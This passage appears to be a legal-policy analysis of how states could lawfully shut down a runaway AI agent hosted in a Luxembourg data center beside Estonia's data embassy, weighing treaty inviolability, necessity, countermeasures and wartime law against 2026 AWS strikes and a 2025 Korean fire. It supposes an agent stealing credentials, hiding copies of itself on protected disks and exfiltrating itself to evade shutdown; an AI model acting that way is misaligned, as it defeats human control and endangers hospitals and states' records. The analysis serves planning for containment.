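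A stop order is close to ideal for the guest state because it doesn't affect the state's machines, network lines or disks. The main exception is when an agent has stolen a ministry's login and is working from the ministry's cloud account. Suspending that account would take the register offline. The provider could avoid this by revoking the stolen login and ending the agent's programs one at a time, but that takes longer. A stop order also does not end ordinary programs that the agent has already started on another company's machines, so officials could still go on to harsher methods after a successful stop.

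### Switching off machines, network lines and power

If software commands no longer work, the provider can switch off the AI tenant's machines. This does not affect a foreign state's data in a reserved room. If the state has dedicated servers, the provider could switch off the wrong machines, but good records should prevent that. In a shared cloud, the provider can usually move other customers' work to different servers first, so a ministry might notice a pause of seconds or minutes. If the agent's files are on a storage system that also holds the state's register, the provider can delete or lock those files and leave the system running.

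Cutting the building's network lines stops the agent from reaching the outside world. It does not damage any disks, and technicians can reverse it quickly if they disabled the connections instead of severing the cables. But the agent keeps running and may still reach other tenants' machines over the building's internal network. The guest state also loses access to its register and can no longer copy it to safety. The acting state could preserve that access by leaving the guest state's own line connected. This is easiest with a reserved room, which can have a separate line, and hardest in a shared cloud, where thousands of customers' traffic runs through the same equipment.

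Cutting the power is more certain to stop the agent, but officials also have to shut down the batteries and generators that take over when the mains supply fails. Firefighters did this at an Amazon site in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Servers that lose power suddenly may not finish what they were writing, and a database may need repairs before it works again. Restarting can also depend on the guest state, because encrypted disks often need a key when the machine starts. If only the ministry holds the key, the provider cannot restore the service alone.

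### Cyber operations, seizure and destruction

A remote cyber operation can be as narrow as deleting one agent's files or as broad as shutting down the software that manages a whole cloud region, so its effect on the register is hard to predict. Operators who break into the management software may gain the same powers as the provider's administrators and could then read, change or delete other customers' files, at least where the customers have not encrypted them. Their code may also spread further than they intended. A reserved room with its own systems and a private line is a good defense against these risks. Dedicated servers help less if they share a network and storage with other tenants.

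Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg does not mention cyber operations. Article 3 forbids Luxembourg's officials to "enter the premises", a phrase that does not easily cover an official typing commands in another building. Article 6 exempts the archives from search without specifying the method, so an official who read the files remotely would breach it as clearly as one who searched them in person. It is much less clear whether an official would breach the treaty by switching the servers off remotely without reading anything.

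Seizure is the method most likely to expose data. Police usually take hardware to examine it, and a disk that holds the agent's files may also hold a ministry's. A reserved room avoids that risk. In a shared cloud, the provider often spreads one customer's files over many disks and keeps several copies, so seizing a few disks might not take the register offline. Police would still hold parts of it, and encryption would then be the main protection.

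Physical destruction causes the most serious harm because it may leave nothing in the building that can be restored. Smoke, heat and water from fire hoses can also reach a locked room that the attacker meant to spare.

### Whether cutting off archives breaches their inviolability

Most shutdowns would make the guest state's data unavailable without letting anyone read it. Whether that breaches the inviolability of archives is the hardest question of interpretation here. No court or tribunal is known to have decided it for data, and the treaty in the Chambre des Députés bill offers good support for either answer.

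Luxembourg would first argue that cutting the power does not breach Article 6, which makes Estonia's archives "inviolable and thus exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution". All four are ways for the authorities to examine property or take legal hold of it, and an official who cuts the power does neither. Other articles deal with availability by requiring a room "in full working condition" and protection against damage, and by giving Estonia priority when force majeure interrupts communications. These articles would add little if inviolability already guaranteed uninterrupted service. The foreign ministry's memorandum supports this reading, because it lists the security of the rooms and data and their inviolability as separate guarantees. Luxembourg could add that the British judges in the Bancoult case explained the inviolability of archives by the need to keep a mission's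 work confidential.

Estonia could answer that the list after "thus" gives only some consequences of inviolability, and that the rule is wider than the list. If the list were complete, an official who wiped the land register without reading it would not have breached Article 6, since erasing data is not a search, requisition, attachment or execution, and hardly anyone would accept that result. The list also includes attachment, which can stop an owner from using property without anyone moving or reading it. An order to keep Estonia's servers switched off would have much the same effect, although attachment secures a legal claim and a safety order does not.

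Two other passages help Estonia. Article 6 counts "data and information systems" as archives, so the protection covers working systems as well as the records in them. An information system that cannot run has lost much of what makes it an information system, whereas a paper file does not depend on power. The preamble describes the treaty's aim as the "successful and effective operation" of the premises. A state that keeps a copy of its data abroad in case of invasion needs to be able to reach it, so secrecy alone is not enough.

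Estonia could also make a weaker argument from Article 6, that Luxembourg may not restrict the use of Estonia's disks. The article bans "any restriction of any kind" on the site's communications and extends the protection "in particular to data storage devices". But the examples that follow are publications, diskettes, films and the like, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of objects that carry messages.

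The stronger reading is probably between the two. Deliberately erasing or destroying the archives should count as a breach of their inviolability, even if nobody reads them. So should an order that singles out Estonia's servers and keeps them switched off for months, because Estonia would lose the use of its records almost as completely as if Luxembourg had requisitioned them. A power cut of a few hours that affects every tenant and leaves the disks intact would probably breach the duty to provide a working room, but not the inviolability of the archives. The treaty sets no time limit, so a tribunal would have to decide how long an outage can last before it breaches inviolability too.

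The answer matters less for Estonia, because it could complain about a power cut under one article or another. It matters more for an embassy that keeps files in a commercial data center. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes those files inviolable without listing forbidden acts, which leaves more room for the wide reading. But the convention does not entitle the embassy to a working server room, so if the wide reading fails, the embassy can rely only on its contract. A Ukrainian ministry's register in a commercial cloud is probably not inviolable at all.

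### A possible copy of the AI system on protected disks

Switching off the agent's own machines may not be enough, because an agent that expected a shutdown could have left a copy of itself elsewhere, or the passwords and programs it would need to return. Officials would then want to check every disk the agent could have reached in the building. If some of those disks hold inviolable archives, inviolability forbids searching them. The emergency clause in Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg does not permit the search either, since it lets Luxembourg presume approval to enter the room but not to read what is stored there.

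Encryption makes the problem worse, because a well-encrypted land register and an encrypted copy of an AI model both look like random data to anyone without the key. Even if the law allowed officials to search every disk, they would need the guest state's help to tell whether the agent was there.

The chance of a hidden copy of the agent depends on how the data is hosted. The agent could get into a reserved room only by breaking into the guest state's own systems over a network, and it has little opportunity to do that if the site has no link to its network. With dedicated servers, the shared storage is the obvious place to look for a copy. In a shared cloud, the agent could have rented or stolen space almost anywhere, so no part of the building is clearly free of it.

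Officials can look for signs of a running AI model without opening a file. A large model uses a lot of electricity, and the provider can see from outside the room if power consumption suddenly rises. It can also see unusual volumes of network traffic. Measuring electricity is hardly a search. Monitoring a guest state's traffic is legally more doubtful, because Estonia's treaty also protects the confidentiality of its communications. Neither method would reveal a copy of the model that was stored but not running.

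A stored copy, however, does nothing until a program runs it. If the machines in the room cannot run a large model at a useful speed, officials probably have time to ask the guest state to check its own disks. They could tell the guest state's engineers which files to look for, and the engineers would search and report the result, so no official of the acting state would read the archives. The acting state would have to trust the report, which is easier between allies and harder if the agent may control the guest state's own network. Small programs are more urgent than stored models because they can run on almost any server.

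While it waits, the acting state could leave the suspect servers running but disconnected. This keeps the data from being read and a hidden agent from getting out, but the guest state can't use its register until the check is finished. If officials would not accept the risk of waiting, they might erase the disks, which would harm the guest state far more than a search would. A rule that forbids officials to search the data could therefore push a frightened government toward disconnecting or destroying it, unless that government believes the guest state will do the search itself.

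### What Amazon's customers lost in the Gulf

The March 2026 drone strikes on AWS are the best recent evidence of how an attack on a cloud region affects its customers. According to Cybersecurity News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted*, the first site was hit at about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1. The impact caused sparks and fire, and the fire department shut off the mains power and the generators. Outlook Business' *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel War, Regional Services Disrupted* gave an early count of at least 60 core services seriously disrupted, including basic computing and storage.

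AWS confirmed that the damage had impaired services used by businesses, financial institutions and government entities, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Private companies described the effects more openly than governments did. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app and contact center went down, and IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reported that the bank sent customers to its branches for urgent transactions. Two other large banks, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, also had problems. TeleGeography reported that the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan had problems as well, and that the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem went down.

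In the first days, Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, said AWS had generally set up its services so that losing one data center would matter relatively little, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). That design depends on the region's other data centers staying in service. Markovic reports that in April a second group of data centers in Bahrain failed and the whole region went offline.

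In September, AWS said it could not recover the data in the Emirati zone that had caught fire on March 1. It was still working on the other two zones there, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. AWS had given up on recovering any data stored only in its Bahrain region, and promised its next update on that region for early 2027.

Neither Haranas nor Markovic says how much data was lost. A ministry with copies in two of the Emirati zones had a good chance of keeping its data, while one with copies in two Bahraini zones could lose both. Ukraine's rules on cloud contracts would not have determined which of these situations a register was in. A guest state that wants its data to survive an attack on a region has to keep a copy outside that region, whatever the provider promises about its design.

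### What South Korea lost in a fire

The Gulf strikes combined a power cut with fire, water and structural damage, so they do not show what a power cut does by itself. A 2025 fire in South Korea is a closer example, because officials also switched off hundreds of systems that had not burned. The fire began on September 26 during work on lithium-ion batteries at the National Information Resources Service, a government data center in Daejeon. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* reports that the fire burned 384 battery packs and most of one floor.

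The South Korean data center fire took down 96 systems directly. Officials shut down hundreds more to prevent further damage, bringing the total to 647, according to Red Hot Cyber's *A single data center on fire, an entire country in digital blackout* (2025). The outage disrupted the postal service, the 119 emergency call service and public warnings, among other services, according to Lee's *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* (2025). The main government portal was also affected.

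The systems that officials had switched off stayed offline for some time after the building was safe. By 7 a.m. on September 28, technicians had restarted more than half of the network equipment at the site and 763 of its 767 core security devices, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway*. A day later, only 47 of the 647 systems were working, according to the newspaper's *As of the morning of the 29th, 47 out of 647 systems*. The government expected to need two to three weeks to recover the 96 systems that had burned. It later extended this estimate to as much as a month, according to Lee's (2025) *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*.

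Even the longer estimate may have been optimistic. By October 23, almost four weeks after the fire, 450 of 709 disrupted services were back and 259 were still offline, according to w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025), which used a higher total than the early reports. If the two counts are comparable, the fire had not destroyed at least 160 of the services still offline. A guest state could therefore lose access to its data for much longer than an afternoon even if a shutdown causes no physical damage. Recovery from a planned shutdown in an undamaged building should still be faster than in Daejeon, where technicians were restarting systems next to a burned server room.

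Most of the data survived. Tom's Hardware reports that 95 of the 96 systems had backups. But none of the 96 had a standby server at another site that could take over at once, and only 28 of all 647 systems did, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. The public went without the services for weeks. The same could happen to a guest state that has a spare copy of its register but nowhere else to run it.

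The exception was G-Drive, an online storage service for government officials. It held 858 terabytes, and the fire destroyed the work files of some 750,000 officials. The government kept these files in its own country, under no foreign state's control, but lost them because it had no backup.

### How long a rescue takes and how often it matters

If an acting state gives notice, the guest state can try to copy its data out before the shutdown. The time needed depends on the amount of data. For example, a network line that carries 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) a second would take about 13 minutes to move 10 terabytes and about nine days to move 10 petabytes.

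A few registers that consist mostly of text could fit into 10 terabytes. Amazon puts its Ukrainian transfers at roughly 10 petabytes in total. South Korea's G-Drive falls in between and would have taken about 19 hours. These times assume that the guest state has the whole line to itself, that the disks can keep up and that another site is ready to receive the data. On a line with a tenth of the capacity, 10 terabytes would take more than two hours instead of 13 minutes, and 10 petabytes would take three months instead of nine days.

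An acting state could often accept a delay of 13 minutes, especially if it used the time to find the right machines, but it could not wait nine days while an agent attacked hospitals. The guest state would have to decide which registers to save first, preferably before any emergency. A faster line also makes waiting more dangerous, because the agent could send out a copy of itself during the delay. A one-terabyte model would need only 80 seconds. The provider would therefore have to block the agent's traffic without blocking the register's, which is simple if the register has a separate line and difficult if the two share equipment.

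If there is no time to copy anything, the harm depends on what remains at home. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a guest state keeps one copy of a register at home and one abroad, and the acting state destroys the copy abroad. The guest state loses the register permanently only if the home copy is also lost before anyone can make a new one. The chance of that might be 0.1 percent in peacetime and 20 percent in a war, which is 200 times as high. If the home copy is already gone, the loss is certain.

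A third copy in another country would reduce the wartime risk a good deal. If it also had a 20 percent chance of being lost, independently of the other, the chance of losing both would be 4 percent. But the losses may well be linked, since one intruder with the right passwords could delete copies in several countries, as may have happened in the attack on Ukraine's justice ministry.

The two calculations tend to get worse for the guest state at the same time. A country at war is more likely to run live services from abroad, so it has more data to move, and it is also more likely to have lost the original. An acting state that knew only that a building contained "a backup" could not tell whether destroying it would force the guest state to spend a few hours making another copy or erase its last record of who owns the land.

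## When a state may lawfully disable the site anyway

A state can sometimes break an international obligation without being legally responsible for it. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the accepted grounds in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them as a statement of customary law. The commission drew on disputes about debts, ships and dams, so applying its rules to an AI shutdown requires some inference.

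A state needs one of these grounds only if the shutdown would otherwise breach a duty. Luxembourg, for example, would breach no duty to Estonia by removing a private firm's machines from the hall next to Estonia's room. A host state probably also needs no such ground to close a commercial data center that holds a Ukrainian ministry's register, because no known treaty obliges it to keep that data available. The grounds matter when a shutdown affects Estonia's room, an embassy's archives or another state's territory.

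### Consent from the guest state and the host state

Under Article 20 of the 2001 articles, a state that agrees to an act cannot complain about it, as long as the acting state stays within the limits of the agreement. In the International Law Commission's (2007) commentary, for example, a state that lets another country's commercial aircraft fly over its territory has not agreed to flights carrying troops. If Estonia agreed by telephone to a two-hour power cut, Luxembourg could not use that agreement to search the disks or keep the servers off for two weeks.

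Consent must be given freely by someone entitled to give it. Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg lets Estonia's authorized representative approve entry to the room, but it does not specify who may waive the protection of the archives, so Luxembourg would be wise to get confirmation from the Estonian government. The commission recalls that the Nuremberg tribunal found that Austria had not consented to its annexation by Germany in 1938, and that coerced consent would not have excused the annexation. By the same reasoning, Luxembourg could not rely on permission from a government that an invader had installed in Estonia.

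The state must also express its consent. According to the commission, it is not enough that the state would have agreed if asked. The emergency clause in Estonia's treaty makes an exception for entry to the room, and the 2001 articles allow special rules of that kind to override them. The treaty has no such clause for the archives. If Luxembourg cannot reach Estonia's government, it therefore has no permission to search or erase the data.

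The host state can consent only for itself. The commission illustrates this with a customs union that Germany and Austria planned in 1931. Germany owed several other countries a duty to respect Austria's independence, and Austria could not release Germany from that duty by agreeing to the union. Similarly, Luxembourg can allow foreign officials to work on its territory but cannot waive the inviolability of Estonia's archives.

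### Whether a runaway AI system is one of the "other emergencies"

An AI agent that is disabling hospital systems is, in the ordinary sense of the words, one of the "other emergencies" in which Luxembourg may presume Estonia's approval to enter the room. It calls for immediate action and endangers safety, even if the patients are far from the building. The foreign ministry's memorandum in the Chambre des Députés file describes the clause simply as an exception for emergencies.

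Estonia could answer that "other emergencies" comes directly after "fire", and lawyers often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things like those already named. Unlike a cyberattack on a distant hospital, a flood or a gas leak is like a fire because it is a physical danger in or near the room, and someone has to go in to deal with it. Estonia could add that cyberattacks were one of the reasons for the project, so the drafters would have mentioned them if they had wanted them to justify entry.

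The agent's location probably matters more than the definition of an emergency. Entering the room is a protective measure only if officials can do something useful there, so the clause is irrelevant if the agent runs in another hall. Luxembourg has its best case if the agent has taken over Estonia's servers and is attacking hospitals from them. If officials only suspect that an unused copy is stored on Estonia's disks, they would struggle to show that they had to enter before asking Estonia to look.

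Officials who enter because the agent is active on Estonia's servers may do what is needed to end the danger. Unplugging the affected server's network cable would often be enough and would leave the data intact. If the agent could still do harm inside the room, the officials could switch the server off. They could not copy the disks for an investigation or take the server away.

It is harder to say whether Luxembourg may delete the agent's own files. Article 6 of the treaty protects data "stored by the Republic of Estonia", and Estonia did not store those files, so Luxembourg could argue that they are not archives. But officials would probably have to search Estonia's archives to find them, which Article 6 forbids. Luxembourg could avoid this problem by asking Estonia's engineers to delete the files.

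Luxembourg should also try to reach Estonia's representative, even though the clause does not expressly require it. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration, France argued that a medical emergency justified removing two officers from a Pacific island where it had promised New Zealand they would stay. The tribunal required France to show, among other things, that it had made a good-faith effort to get New Zealand's consent. The case concerned a different excuse, but an arbitrator judging an entry to Estonia's room might well ask for the same effort.

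### Countermeasures against the host state

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. If a dangerous AI agent in a Luxembourg data center were attacking another state's hospitals, and Luxembourg knew this and made no reasonable effort to stop it, the injured state might take a countermeasure against Luxembourg. It could argue that hacking the data center, which would normally infringe Luxembourg's sovereignty, was a lawful response. It could not take a countermeasure against Estonia merely because Estonia's records are in the same building, since Estonia has done nothing wrong.

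The outside state would first have to call on Luxembourg to meet its obligations. In urgent cases it could skip the usual notice and offer of negotiations, but it would still have to make that demand. The countermeasure could not involve force, and it would have to be proportionate and as reversible as possible. The outside state would also act at its own risk, because the excuse would fail if a tribunal later found that Luxembourg had done enough.

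A countermeasure must also be meant to make the other state comply with its obligations. An outside state that shuts the agent down itself has trouble meeting this requirement, because it is doing what Luxembourg should have done rather than pressing Luxembourg to act. *Countermeasures*, a compilation of the commission's commentary and related rulings, describes a 2007 arbitration over a Mexican tax. The tribunal rejected Mexico's defense that the tax was a countermeasure, because Mexico had not enacted it to make the United States comply with a trade agreement. Keeping the whole data center offline until Luxembourg acted would fit the rule better, but it would harm Estonia more.

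Even a lawful countermeasure against Luxembourg would not excuse a wrong to Estonia. The commission distinguishes a third country's rights from its interests. A countermeasure that breaches a duty to a third country remains wrongful toward that country, but harm to its interests alone is not enough. For example, if one country suspends a trade agreement with another, companies in a third country may go bankrupt, but they cannot complain if they had no right to the trade. Estonia would therefore have to show that the outside state owed it a duty. The 2017 treaty does not create one, so Estonia would have to rely on its sovereignty over government data, which is a less settled argument.

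### Whether a data embassy's archives are diplomatic

Now suppose that Estonia learns that the agent is running on its servers and refuses to act, which arguably breaches its treaty duty not to misuse the room. Luxembourg might then want to suspend some of its treaty duties as a countermeasure. But Article 50 of the 2001 articles forbids countermeasures that infringe the inviolability of "diplomatic or consular agents, premises, archives and documents". Estonia would argue that this protection covers its registers in Luxembourg.

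The treaty gives Estonia some support. Its preamble places the agreement "in the spirit of" the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations and within the framework of the two countries' diplomatic relations. Luxembourg must treat the site's official communications as it treats an embassy's, and Estonia may send them by diplomatic courier. Estonia could also cite one of the commission's reasons for the rule, which was the fear that diplomats would become "resident hostages" if a host state could retaliate against them. A host state could put similar pressure on a guest state by holding the last copy of its population register.

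Luxembourg could reply that the site is not an embassy and that the diplomatic convention does not apply to it, as its foreign ministry told parliament in 2017. The treaty calls the data archives "of the Republic of Estonia", not of a mission. According to *Countermeasures*, the exemption exists mainly to let the two states keep communicating so that they can settle their dispute. Estonia's ambassador can negotiate without the data held at the site, such as the copy of the land register. Diplomatic law also gives a host state other remedies against an abusive mission, such as expelling diplomats, but it provides no equivalent remedies for a server room.

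Luxembourg has the better argument on the wording, though the hostage comparison is a good reason to extend the rule. Even if Estonia lost this point, Luxembourg could take only limited countermeasures. Suspending the ban on entry long enough to disconnect the agent might be proportionate. Erasing the registers would not be, because it would be irreversible and go far beyond what was needed to make Estonia cooperate. Luxembourg would still have to accept arbitration under the treaty.

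### Necessity

Necessity is more promising, because it does not depend on any wrongdoing by the guest state. The ICJ accepted it as part of customary law in a 1997 case about a dam project on the Danube, although Hungary failed to meet the conditions there. The court added that the state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met them. Article 25 of the 2001 articles lists the conditions:

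- The act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.
- It does not seriously impair an essential interest of the state owed the duty, or of the international community as a whole.
- The duty in question does not itself exclude necessity.
- The acting state has not contributed to the situation.

An AI agent that is shutting down hospitals is a grave and imminent peril. A model that has only done badly in a safety test probably is not, because the commission says a state must establish the peril objectively and not just fear it. Some uncertainty is acceptable if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly shows the danger. A government planning a shutdown should therefore keep the logs and expert assessments that persuaded it.

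Under the "only way" condition, a state cannot plead necessity if it has another lawful option, even a more expensive or less convenient one. If technicians can isolate the agent's racks in an hour, Luxembourg cannot justify cutting power to Estonia's room unless an hour's delay would be disastrous. It would also have to consider powering the room with a temporary generator. The commission counts cooperation with other states as an alternative, so Luxembourg would probably have to ask Estonia for help if there was time.

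### Whether a population register is an essential interest

The commission does not define essential interests in advance. States have pleaded necessity to protect the environment, the safety of civilians and the existence of the state itself. A population register should count as an essential interest of the guest state, because without one a government would find it hard to run elections, pay pensions or issue passports. Estonia's land register is also a strong candidate because it has no paper version.

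But the essential interest is in having a usable register, not in keeping one particular disk. Whether other copies survive therefore changes the answer, as in these inferred outcomes:

| What the guest state has elsewhere | Power cut of one day | Destruction of the disks |
|---|---|---|
| A working original and another backup | Hardly any impairment | Probably not serious |
| A current copy, but no other site ready to run the service | Possibly serious if urgent services stop | Serious if the service stays down for weeks |
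| No other copy | Probably not serious if the data survives and no urgent service depends on it | Almost certainly serious |

The hardest case is one in which destroying the last copy would save thousands of lives. Read literally, Article 25 rules out a plea of necessity here, because the act would seriously impair an essential interest of the guest state. Under the commission's commentary, however, the interest that the acting state protects must outweigh all other considerations on a reasonable assessment, and the lives would almost certainly outweigh the records. A tribunal would probably follow the commentary in such an extreme case, but a government that destroyed the last copy to prevent only financial losses would have little chance under either reading.

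The acting state also has to know, or make a reasonable effort to find out, what copies exist. A guest state may be reluctant to share this, because an enemy could use a list of backup sites. The guest state could confirm that a usable copy exists without saying where.

### Limits on the plea of necessity

Estonia could argue that its treaty excludes necessity for the archives, because the emergency exception covers only the room. The commission accepts that a treaty can exclude necessity implicitly, especially if the drafters meant it to apply when the state that has to perform it is in great danger. Luxembourg could answer that this treaty was meant for a crisis in Estonia, not one in Luxembourg. Luxembourg's answer seems slightly stronger, because a treaty's silence is weak evidence that a state meant to give up a plea available under general law.

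A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger. Merely allowing a data center to open would not count as a substantial contribution. Ignoring weeks of warnings about the agent might, and funding its development as a cyber weapon almost certainly would. An outside state whose agency had released the agent could not plead necessity to disable the building where it ended up.

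The nearest precedent for destroying something to stop a spreading danger is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. After other attempts to limit the spill failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. No state protested, and although Britain offered no legal justification, the commission treats the case as support for necessity. The precedent would help Luxembourg more than an outside state, because the tanker was outside any country's territorial waters and carried no public records.

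The commission also says that other rules, not Article 25, govern when states may use military force against one another. An outside state could perhaps rely on necessity to justify a limited cyber operation, but it could not do so for an airstrike on a data center in Luxembourg.

If the plea succeeds, it excuses Luxembourg only while the emergency lasts. Luxembourg would have to restore Estonia's power as soon as that was safe. Article 27 leaves open whether a state must pay for material losses it caused while it had a valid excuse. Estonia would have a good case for compensation, since it would have suffered the loss for other people's safety.

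Luxembourg could not easily rely on two related excuses, force majeure and distress. As under the treaty, force majeure would not cover a minister's order to cut the power. It might apply if the agent had disabled the building's power supply and engineers could not restore it. Distress covers an official who has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care. It could excuse a technician who cut the power to free a trapped colleague, but not a government acting to protect the public at large.

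### Self-defense against an AI system

The United Nations Charter allows a state to use force in self-defense if an armed attack occurs. Many governments and lawyers judge a cyber operation by whether its effects resemble those of a conventional attack, so disabling a power grid or hospital equipment might count as an armed attack if it killed many people, but stealing passwords would not.

It would still be unclear who had attacked. Self-defense against Luxembourg would normally require an attack for which Luxembourg was responsible, and a private firm's runaway AI agent is not part of Luxembourg's armed forces. Some governments believe they may also use force against an armed group in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop it, but others reject this. The argument fits poorly with an agent that nobody directs, and it would fail anyway if the host state were ready to switch the agent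 off.

An incident from 1837 is a closer match than most modern ones. British forces entered the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a privately owned vessel carrying recruits and supplies to rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, demanded that Britain prove a need for self-defense that left "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The commission considers the incident a case of necessity from a time when the law on force was quite different. An outside state could no longer justify bombing a data center just by meeting Webster's test.

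Even lawful self-defense might not excuse the harm to Estonia. Article 21 of the 2001 articles excuses what a defending state does to its attacker, but the commission deliberately left open whether it also excuses harm to third states. If Luxembourg were the attacker, Estonia would still be a third state with records stored there.

Diplomatic archives remain inviolable during armed conflict, according to *Countermeasures*, so a host state at war with the guest state must still respect the guest state's embassy files. Estonia's treaty has no similar wartime provision, but it also has no provision ending the protection when a war begins.

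### The 2026 debate over data centers as military targets

In a war, another body of law determines what an attacker may hit. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* sets out the usual two-part test, under which a building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) stresses that a building is either a military objective or a civilian object, with no intermediate category for "dual-use" objects.

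A runaway AI agent does not fit this test well. If it serves no armed force, the building that hosts it does not contribute to military action, however dangerous the agent is. That could change if an enemy's forces were using the agent to choose targets or break into military networks.

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 divided commentators. The Intercept (2026) reported legal scholars' view that a cloud becomes a lawful target when a military runs on it. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) agrees that this is sometimes true, but finds that public evidence does not establish that Iran's strikes were lawful. The researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the sites were very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Moffet and Travers (2026) go furthest in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, where they consider attacks on data centers generally prohibited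 and Iran's strikes likely war crimes.

Much of this disagreement is about facts, because nobody has shown publicly that a military was using those particular buildings. Just Security therefore gives no final verdict, but notes that an attacker in doubt must generally treat a building as civilian. A cloud company's military contract is not enough to make a building a lawful target, because the building itself has to serve the military. This rule is the most useful point for a guest state, since many large cloud companies now have military contracts.

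Lawyers also disagree about how the law treats civilian servers inside a building that is a military objective. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as one target, so an attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers in it as incidental harm. The ICRC holds that the attacker must count damage to civilian parts and take feasible precautions to spare them. Under the ICRC's approach, damage to Estonia's registers would count if the attacker could identify the servers as civilian, which should be possible for a reserved room whose existence is public. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* points out that large cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients, so an attacker might not know that a Ukrainian register was in the building.

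Moffet and Travers think a physical strike on a mixed data center may be indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers unless they are physically separate from the others. A cyber operation might be able to disable only those servers. Under the ICRC's approach, an attacker with that ability would have to consider using it before bombing a building that contains the room holding Estonia's data.

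Losing the register may count for less than losing the machine that holds it. The ICRC says the law is still unsettled on whether civilian data has the same protection as civilian objects. If it does not, an attacker would count the wrecked servers as civilian harm but perhaps not the lost records. RUSI includes outages and data loss among the possible civilian harms. Just Security more cautiously says that mere inconvenience does not count, and that lawyers disagree about whether a loss of function without physical consequences does. Foreseeable deaths from a failed medical service would count on any view.

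This gap matters for guest states. ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that digital operations in wartime have disabled courts, border controls and other government services, causing significant economic and social harm. A missing land register could ruin many families without injuring anyone, so a test based only on physical damage would understate the loss.

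Backups affect both the military advantage and the civilian harm expected from an attack. If the enemy keeps its military data in several places, destroying one building brings less advantage. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) argues that such backups should not affect whether the building is a military objective, and Just Security reaches much the same conclusion. By similar reasoning, a surviving copy of a population register would reduce the expected civilian harm, while the loss of the only copy would add to it if losing data counts as civilian harm at all.

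The host state also has a duty to take feasible steps to protect civilians from attacks. These could include keeping military AI out of the building where Estonia's registers are. Moffet and Travers compare data centers that mix military and civilian systems to munitions factories in residential areas, and want states to physically separate the two. *In the Line of Fire* (2026), by Hickey, Glick and colleagues, who advise companies, warns that this may not yet be feasible for many cloud providers, whose military and civilian customers often share hardware. It also describes the ICRC's "digital emblem", a machine-readable sign for the protected systems of hospitals and certain humanitarian organizations. A population register would not normally qualify for it.

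Governments may still clarify some of this. The ICRC has asked a new United Nations forum on digital security to study how to protect data centers exposed to military operations, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*.

### Authorization by the Security Council

The United Nations Security Council can override most of these obstacles. If it decides that an AI system threatens international peace, it can order states to cut communications, or authorize force if milder measures would be inadequate. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter obligations prevail over those under any other international agreement. In the 1992 Lockerbie case, the ICJ provisionally accepted that Charter obligations include carrying out the council's binding decisions. A resolution ordering Luxembourg to shut down the data center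 would therefore prevail over its treaty with Estonia.

The resolution's wording would matter because Article 103 refers to obligations, so it applies most clearly when the council orders a state to act. Many lawyers think it also applies when the council only authorizes a state to act, because the authorization would otherwise achieve little. Article 103 mentions agreements but not customary law, which leaves some room for argument about protections that do not come from a treaty.

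A resolution to stop an AI agent would not automatically permit a state to search or destroy foreign archives. If a state could carry out the resolution without touching Estonia's disks, the resolution would not conflict with the treaty, and the treaty would still apply. The council could avoid the dispute by stating what a state may do to other tenants' data.

The Security Council can act quickly when its members agree. In 1990, it condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait the day it happened. But any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, so a state can't count on getting one in time. A permanent member might use its veto if the agent came from one of its own companies or if it wanted to keep using the technology.

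### The same building and three acting states

Suppose a private firm's AI agent is running in the Luxembourg data center that also contains Estonia's room. The agent is attacking hospitals in several countries, and neither the firm nor the developer can stop it. Estonia has not consented to anything, and the Security Council has not acted.

| Act | Luxembourg | Outside state with Luxembourg's consent | Outside state without consent |
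|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting only the agent's machines | Needs no excuse toward Estonia | Needs no excuse toward either country | Needs a countermeasure or necessity toward Luxembourg |
| Cutting power to the whole building | Needs necessity toward Estonia | Luxembourg needs necessity toward Estonia | Needs an excuse toward Luxembourg, and perhaps toward Estonia |
| Entering Estonia's room | May presume approval only if the agent is active there | Luxembourg must normally keep foreign officials out | Breaches Luxembourg's sovereignty and perhaps Estonia's |
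| Bombing the building | Could hardly show that this was the only way | The same problem for Luxembourg | Needs self-defense |

Luxembourg has the most options, because it controls the site and can usually act without harming Estonia. Its engineers could disconnect the agent's machines while its foreign ministry called the Estonian government. If that failed and they had to cut the power, Luxembourg would have a good case for necessity as long as Estonia's data survived and urgent services could run elsewhere. Its case would be weaker if it had known about the agent for weeks, or if it kept the power off after the danger had passed.

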